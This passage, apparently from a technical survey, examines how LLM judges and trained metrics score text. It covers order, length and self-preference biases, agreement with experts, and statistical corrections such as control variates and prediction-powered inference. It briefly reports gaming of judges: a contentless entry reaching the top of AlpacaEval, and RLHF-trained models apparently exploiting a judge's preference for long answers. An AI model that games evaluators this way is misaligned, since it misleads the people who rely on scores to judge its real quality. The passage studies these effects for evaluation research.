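The correction raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with user votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement is plausible but not certain (p = 0.07), and Arena users may also vote for style. The stronger evidence for the correction is that asking a model for more or less detail now changes its score much less.

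As with the regression for summaries, the correction can also remove credit for useful content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* reports that length affects judges' preferences through the amount of information an answer contains. Nor does the correction protect against other ways of gaming the judge: an entry with no useful content later reached the top of the leaderboard, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*

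### Answer order

Many judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with human verdicts, with built-in reasoning switched off for several newer models. They measured how far the share of wins for the first position differed from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen also had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so a judge can give almost the same verdicts each time and still be strongly biased.

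The bias depends on the task as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a difference of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict on 908 pairs of news summaries depended on their order, and in 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of similar length and required the judge to pick a winner from each pair. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the judge's choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping the order changed the choice in 55.4% of pairs across four families of older open models. A judge that guessed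 at random would change its choice half the time, so the higher rate indicates a preference for a position.

Randomising the order of the two outputs, as AlpacaEval does, keeps position bias from favouring one model but pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose position alone decides 40% of verdicts, and a model wins 80% of the rest. Its measured win rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%. Running each comparison in both orders detects the bias but requires twice as many judgments. Zarei and colleagues also let judges declare a tie and had them consider each criterion separately. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

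Scoring texts one at a time does not entirely remove order effects. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing the order within the scoring rubric changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge.

### Length bias in newer judges

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 for summaries of uncontrolled length, where the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. When they held summaries to a fixed length budget, the longer one won 57%.

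Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, so different models cannot fully explain the contrast. The task and prompt probably matter more. A longer summary can include more of the article, so the 74% does not reflect bias alone, and Zarei and colleagues had no human verdicts to separate bias from a justified preference for fuller summaries. Norman and colleagues also warn against applying their result to other prompts.

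### A preference for their own answers

A judge may often choose its own answers because they are good. It may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how often a judge chooses its own inferior answer with how often it chooses another model's inferior answer to the same question. With this control, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained.

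The remaining self-preference varied between models. On AlpacaEval questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 43.5% and 22.9 points. Other language models decided which answers were inferior, so these figures may include their mistakes. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found that an apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good texts from bad ones.

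Judges may also favour models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues compared the support that each family's answers received from a judge of the same family and from the other judges. The same-family judge gave 6.7 percentage points more support on average (range 3.4 to 8.4). That average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0, so a judge's family could change the order of closely matched models. Familiarity may be part of the cause, because judges assigned a higher probability to text from their own family.

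### Agreement with experts

Some recent judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores correlated at 0.57 with each other, 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's, and 0.43 with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B's. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge agreed with 68% of individual expert verdicts on research reports, a higher rate than experts agreed with each other, but the test had only ten pairs.

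Other studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84 between judges and experts on three narrowly defined scores, which is within the range for pairs of experts. The evidence is weaker in law, where *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found no reliable agreement between several older models and one expert on 30 documents.

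Translation results are mixed. Almaghout and colleagues compared scores in 44 combinations of language pair and text type from the 2025 WMT data. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores agreed with human scores significantly better than the human scores agreed with each other in 8 combinations, and significantly worse in 20.

A judge that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on correctness. Norman and colleagues also warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement. But if chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Much of the difference probably arises because the 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called ties.

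The choice of human raters can matter even more than the choice of judge. Narayanan compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings of the same summaries by three experts and five crowd workers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the model's scores did, although the crowd workers agreed well with each other. Language models don't generally agree better with experts, however. Almaghout and colleagues cite a survey of 20 tasks in which the models agreed better with non-experts.

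Experts can also disagree for good reasons. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded answers to the Thai bar exam. Where the rules left room for interpretation, one examiner differed from the other two, and no model reproduced the minority view. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the majority would not notice that this view was missing.

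### LLM judges or small trained metrics

A full AlpacaEval run costs less than $10, so the cost of a judge hardly matters when comparing a few chatbots. Training a system takes far more scores. Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy on a million summaries. Scoring that many with a judge, at 1,800 tokens per prompt, would take 1.8 billion input tokens. At the April 2026 prices listed by Norman and colleagues, this would cost $270 with GPT-4o-mini and $9,000 with Claude Opus 4.6, not including any reasoning the judge writes. A small trained metric can score the summaries on the developer's own hardware.

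Small metrics are also easier to reproduce. Anyone can run the 2021 version of BLEURT-20 today and get comparable scores. Norman and colleagues point out that companies sometimes change hosted models without notice. If one of those models is the judge, a chatbot's win rate might change even if its answers stay the same. A developer can avoid this by keeping a copy of an open model and its prompt, but some reasoning judges still give different results from run to run.

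Both kinds of metric are vulnerable to systems tuned against them. GPT-4.1 ranked translation systems well at WMT in 2025 even when some had been tuned on other metrics, but this does not show how well it would rank systems tuned on GPT-4.1 itself. On AlpacaEval, the models that lost most from the length correction were open ones trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that some had benefited from the judge's preference for long answers.

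An LLM judge is the better choice for a new task without ratings, or for checking instructions that change often, as long as its verdicts agree with those of suitable people on that task. The AlpacaEval developers recommend their judge for quick tests during development, but not as a replacement for human evaluation in decisions such as whether to release a model. A small trained metric makes more sense when a developer has many relevant ratings and needs millions of scores or a measurement that stays the same for years. The metric will need new ratings as the systems it scores improve.

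## Correcting a metric with a small human sample

A developer who wants to know a system's average quality can combine a metric with a few human ratings. The metric scores every output, people rate a random sample, and the ratings correct the metric's average. The result is right on average even if the metric is poor. A better metric reduces the number of ratings needed. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) tested the method and found a reduction of only 7% to 13%.

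### The metric as a control variate

Suppose a system writes 1,000 summaries, and a metric gives them an average of 70 out of 100. People rate a random 50 of them and give an average of 58. On the same 50 summaries, the metric's average is 66, which is 4 points below its average on all 1,000. The sample therefore seems slightly worse than the full set, so 58 is probably too low. Adding the 4 points gives a corrected estimate of 62.

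The metric's leniency does not affect this result. If it scored every summary 20 points higher, its averages would be 90 and 86, and the difference would still be 4.

Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. The general formula is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − α(gᵢ − ḡ)]

where n is the number of rated outputs, yᵢ is the human rating of output i, gᵢ is the metric's score for it, and ḡ is the metric's average over all outputs. The constant α, which was 1 in the example, sets how strongly the metric influences the estimate. In a random sample, gᵢ − ḡ is zero on average. The estimate therefore has the same expected value as the plain average of the ratings, for any fixed α and any metric.

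The benefit is a lower variance. Ratings vary partly because some outputs are better than others (variance σ_f²) and partly because of rater noise (variance σ_a²). Here f is the average score that an unlimited number of similar raters would give an output. The plain average of n ratings has a variance of (σ_f² + σ_a²)/n. With the control variate, this becomes

variance = (1/n) [σ_f² + σ_a² − 2α Cov(f, g) + α² Var(g)]

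The variance is smallest when α = Cov(f, g)/Var(g):

variance = (1/n) [σ_f²(1 − ρ²) + σ_a²]

where ρ is the correlation between f and the metric. Dividing the first variance by this one, and writing γ for σ_a²/σ_f², gives the efficiency gain:

gain = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

A gain of 2 means half as many ratings give the same precision. In general, the share of ratings saved is ρ²/(1 + γ). Chaganty and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method using the same ratings and metric has a lower worst-case variance. In practice, developers have to estimate α from the ratings, which adds a small bias that shrinks quickly as n grows.

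| Rater noise γ | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 | Perfect metric, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 64% | 100% |
| 0.36 | 12% | 47% | 74% |
| 1 | 8% | 32% | 50% |

When γ is 1, even a perfect metric only halves the number of ratings needed. Such a metric captures every difference between outputs, but all its scores could still be too high by the same amount. Estimating that amount requires ratings, and each rating is noisy.

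### Savings on summaries and answers

Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 judgments from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Some rated news summaries for fluency, redundancy and overall quality, and others checked answers to questions from the MS MARCO dataset. The researchers used BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR (another word-overlap metric) and a measure of sentence similarity as control variates.

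The savings were small because the metrics were poor and the ratings were noisy. For one question-answering system, ROUGE-L correlated with the human judgments at only ρ = 0.31. Of 1,455 different answers, 56% were correct but had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5. Rater noise (γ) was 0.95 for judgments of whether an answer was correct according to at least one source paragraph, and 1.00 for ratings of the overall quality of summaries. With a ρ of 0.31 and a γ of 0.95, the formula predicts a saving of about 5%.

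Workers also edited the summaries to improve them, and the researchers used the amount of editing as a measure of quality. This lowered γ to 0.36, and the gain for one summarizer rose from 1.06 to 1.15. But an edited summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating. By a rough calculation, reaching the same precision relative to the variation in quality would take 37% fewer edited summaries than ratings but cost about two thirds more.

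The researchers also estimated that a perfect metric would achieve gains of 2.38 to 7.25. The upper figure is well above the formula's limit of 3.8 for a γ of 0.36. They used the average of two or three ratings as the perfect metric, so that average probably shared some of the noise in the ratings it was supposed to predict.

The metric also has to score many more outputs than people rate. If it scores only the rated ones, gᵢ − ḡ averages zero and the correction disappears. When people rate n of N outputs, the correction keeps roughly 1 − n/N of the possible saving. That is 95% for 50 ratings out of 1,000, but only 69% for 25 out of 80.

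### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, extends the idea from averages to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improved the method and wrote it as a loss to minimize:

L(θ) = L_human(θ) + λ [L_unrated(θ) − L_rated(θ)]

θ is the quantity to estimate, and L_human is the loss on the human ratings. The other two losses use the metric's scores in place of ratings, on the unrated and the rated outputs. If both sets are random samples of the same kind of output, the difference in brackets is zero on average. With squared-error loss, the best θ is the corrected average from the summary example, with λ in place of α. With logistic loss, the same formula can rank chatbots from pairwise votes.

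The original method set λ to 1, which can give a worse estimate than using the ratings alone. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate. A λ near 0 gives the metric almost no weight.

The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the choice of λ matters. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and an LLM judge recognizes 70% of the correct answers and 70% of the incorrect ones. If there are many unrated answers, a developer would need about 24% more human labels with λ at 1 than without the judge, but 15% fewer with the best λ, about 0.39. With a judge that recognizes 90% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones, the developer would need 42% fewer labels with λ at 1 and 50% fewer with the best λ.

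### How much LLM judges save

Measured savings are mostly smaller than those in these examples. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) used GPT-4 and several reward models as control variates to estimate one chatbot's win rate against another. It used 33,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and about 3,360 from MT-Bench, and averaged the savings over pairs of chatbots with at least 100 votes.

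| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned on votes | 24.8% | 12.6% |

In this study, the saving is ρ², because ρ is the correlation with single votes and already reflects rater noise. Fine-tuning tripled the saving on Chatbot Arena, even though the training votes included none on the chatbot under test. When the researchers used GPT-4's verdicts without human votes, the estimated win rates had a large error.

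Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, found somewhat larger savings when they ranked 20 language models. They took 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes, treated most of them as unknown, and used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in place of the missing votes. Ordinary ranking needed 20% to 25% more votes to match the precision of PPI++, so PPI++ saved 17% to 20% of the votes. With the best of the other judges they tried, the saving was about 26%.

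Better judges should save more human labels, but the savings are limited when the system under test is as good as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no correction method can save more than half of the labels in that case, and they found even smaller savings in their experiments.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) offers software that applies PPI to common significance tests for small evaluations. One example compares three models on 80 items each, with 25 human labels. The software requires at least 15 labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. GPT-4's average ρ² of 0.12 in the study by Zhou and colleagues is below the 0.2 cutoff. With so few labels, the estimate of λ is also unreliable, and its error could easily cancel out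 a 12% saving.

Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on uncorrected judge scores. For many measures in the simulations, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect". This is probably because a slight bias toward one system hardly lowers agreement, while less noisy scores make the resulting false lead more likely to reach significance.

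### Reusing ratings for another system

A developer may want to save more labels by rating one system's outputs and using the result to correct the judge's scores for others. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a method that makes this tempting. It estimates the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of all answers, the estimated accuracy is

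(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose system B is right 60% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on B's answers. The judge accepts 62% of them, and the formula gives (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 60%, which is correct. System A is right 70% of the time, but its style leads the judge to reject more of its correct answers, which lowers the sensitivity to 0.75. The judge accepts 58.5% of A's answers. With the sensitivity and specificity measured on B, the formula gives 55% for A, so A seems 5 points worse than B when it is actually better.

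Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. With Mistral Large as the judge, the formula's denominator on biology questions was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. A small denominator magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ avoided the problem in Fiedler's simulations because it used ratings of each model's own outputs, but this requires more labels.

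### When a biased metric beats a human study

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth if it is based on few ratings. Wei and Jia calculated how many human judgments are needed to match a metric's accuracy at choosing the better of two systems. For translations into English from the 2016 to 2019 WMT contests, BERTScore was as accurate as a human evaluation with about 600 judgments per system. Detecting a 1-point difference on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgments, even with no rater noise. The top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were less than 3 points apart.

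The table shows an invented comparison in which one system is 2 points better. Single ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the metric's estimate of the difference between the systems has a standard error of 0.5 points. The metric is biased in favour of the worse system.

| Method | Chance of choosing the worse system |
|---|---|
| 100 ratings per system | 29% |
| 100 ratings per system, with a control variate that saves 20% | 26% |
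| Metric alone, bias of 1 point | 2% |
| Metric alone, bias of 3 points | 98% |
| 2,000 ratings per system | 0.6% |

The control variate hardly helps here because 100 ratings are too few even with it. The metric alone is far better if its bias is smaller than the real difference, but almost always wrong if its bias is larger.

A metric alone is therefore reasonable for comparing two similar versions of a system, if earlier ratings show that its bias between such versions is small. It is risky when the systems have very different styles, or when a developer has tuned one of them on a related metric, as in the 2025 WMT contest. The risk also depends on the type of text. Even with unlimited test data, BERTScore would have chosen the wrong system in 8.6% of translation comparisons and 33.8% of summary comparisons. When the risk is high, or when a developer needs a dependable estimate of quality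 itself, the corrected average is safer, provided there are enough ratings.

### Limits of the correction

The correction applies only to the metric's average score. If a metric scores half of all summaries 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low, its average is already right, and even a perfect correction would leave every score off by 20 points. Similarly, a metric's average over ten languages can be accurate even if its scores for one language are far off, and detecting that error requires people to rate enough outputs in that language.

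The rated outputs must also be a random sample of those the developer wants to evaluate. Boyeau and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals may otherwise be invalid, although they describe a version that adjusts for known differences. If the metric was trained on the same ratings, its errors on those outputs will probably be unusually small, and the correction will be too weak.

Correcting the average does not stop a system from exploiting the metric. Subtracting the same 8 points from every score leaves the order unchanged, so best-of-N selection would pick the same outputs and training would still reward the same flaws. New ratings after each round of training could reveal over-optimization that ratings of earlier outputs could not.

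Rater error also remains, but a developer can reduce it by having experts rate the small sample. Boyeau and colleagues note that cheap crowd ratings can then replace the metric, with the expert ratings as the standard. The estimate would have the experts' biases instead of the crowd workers'.
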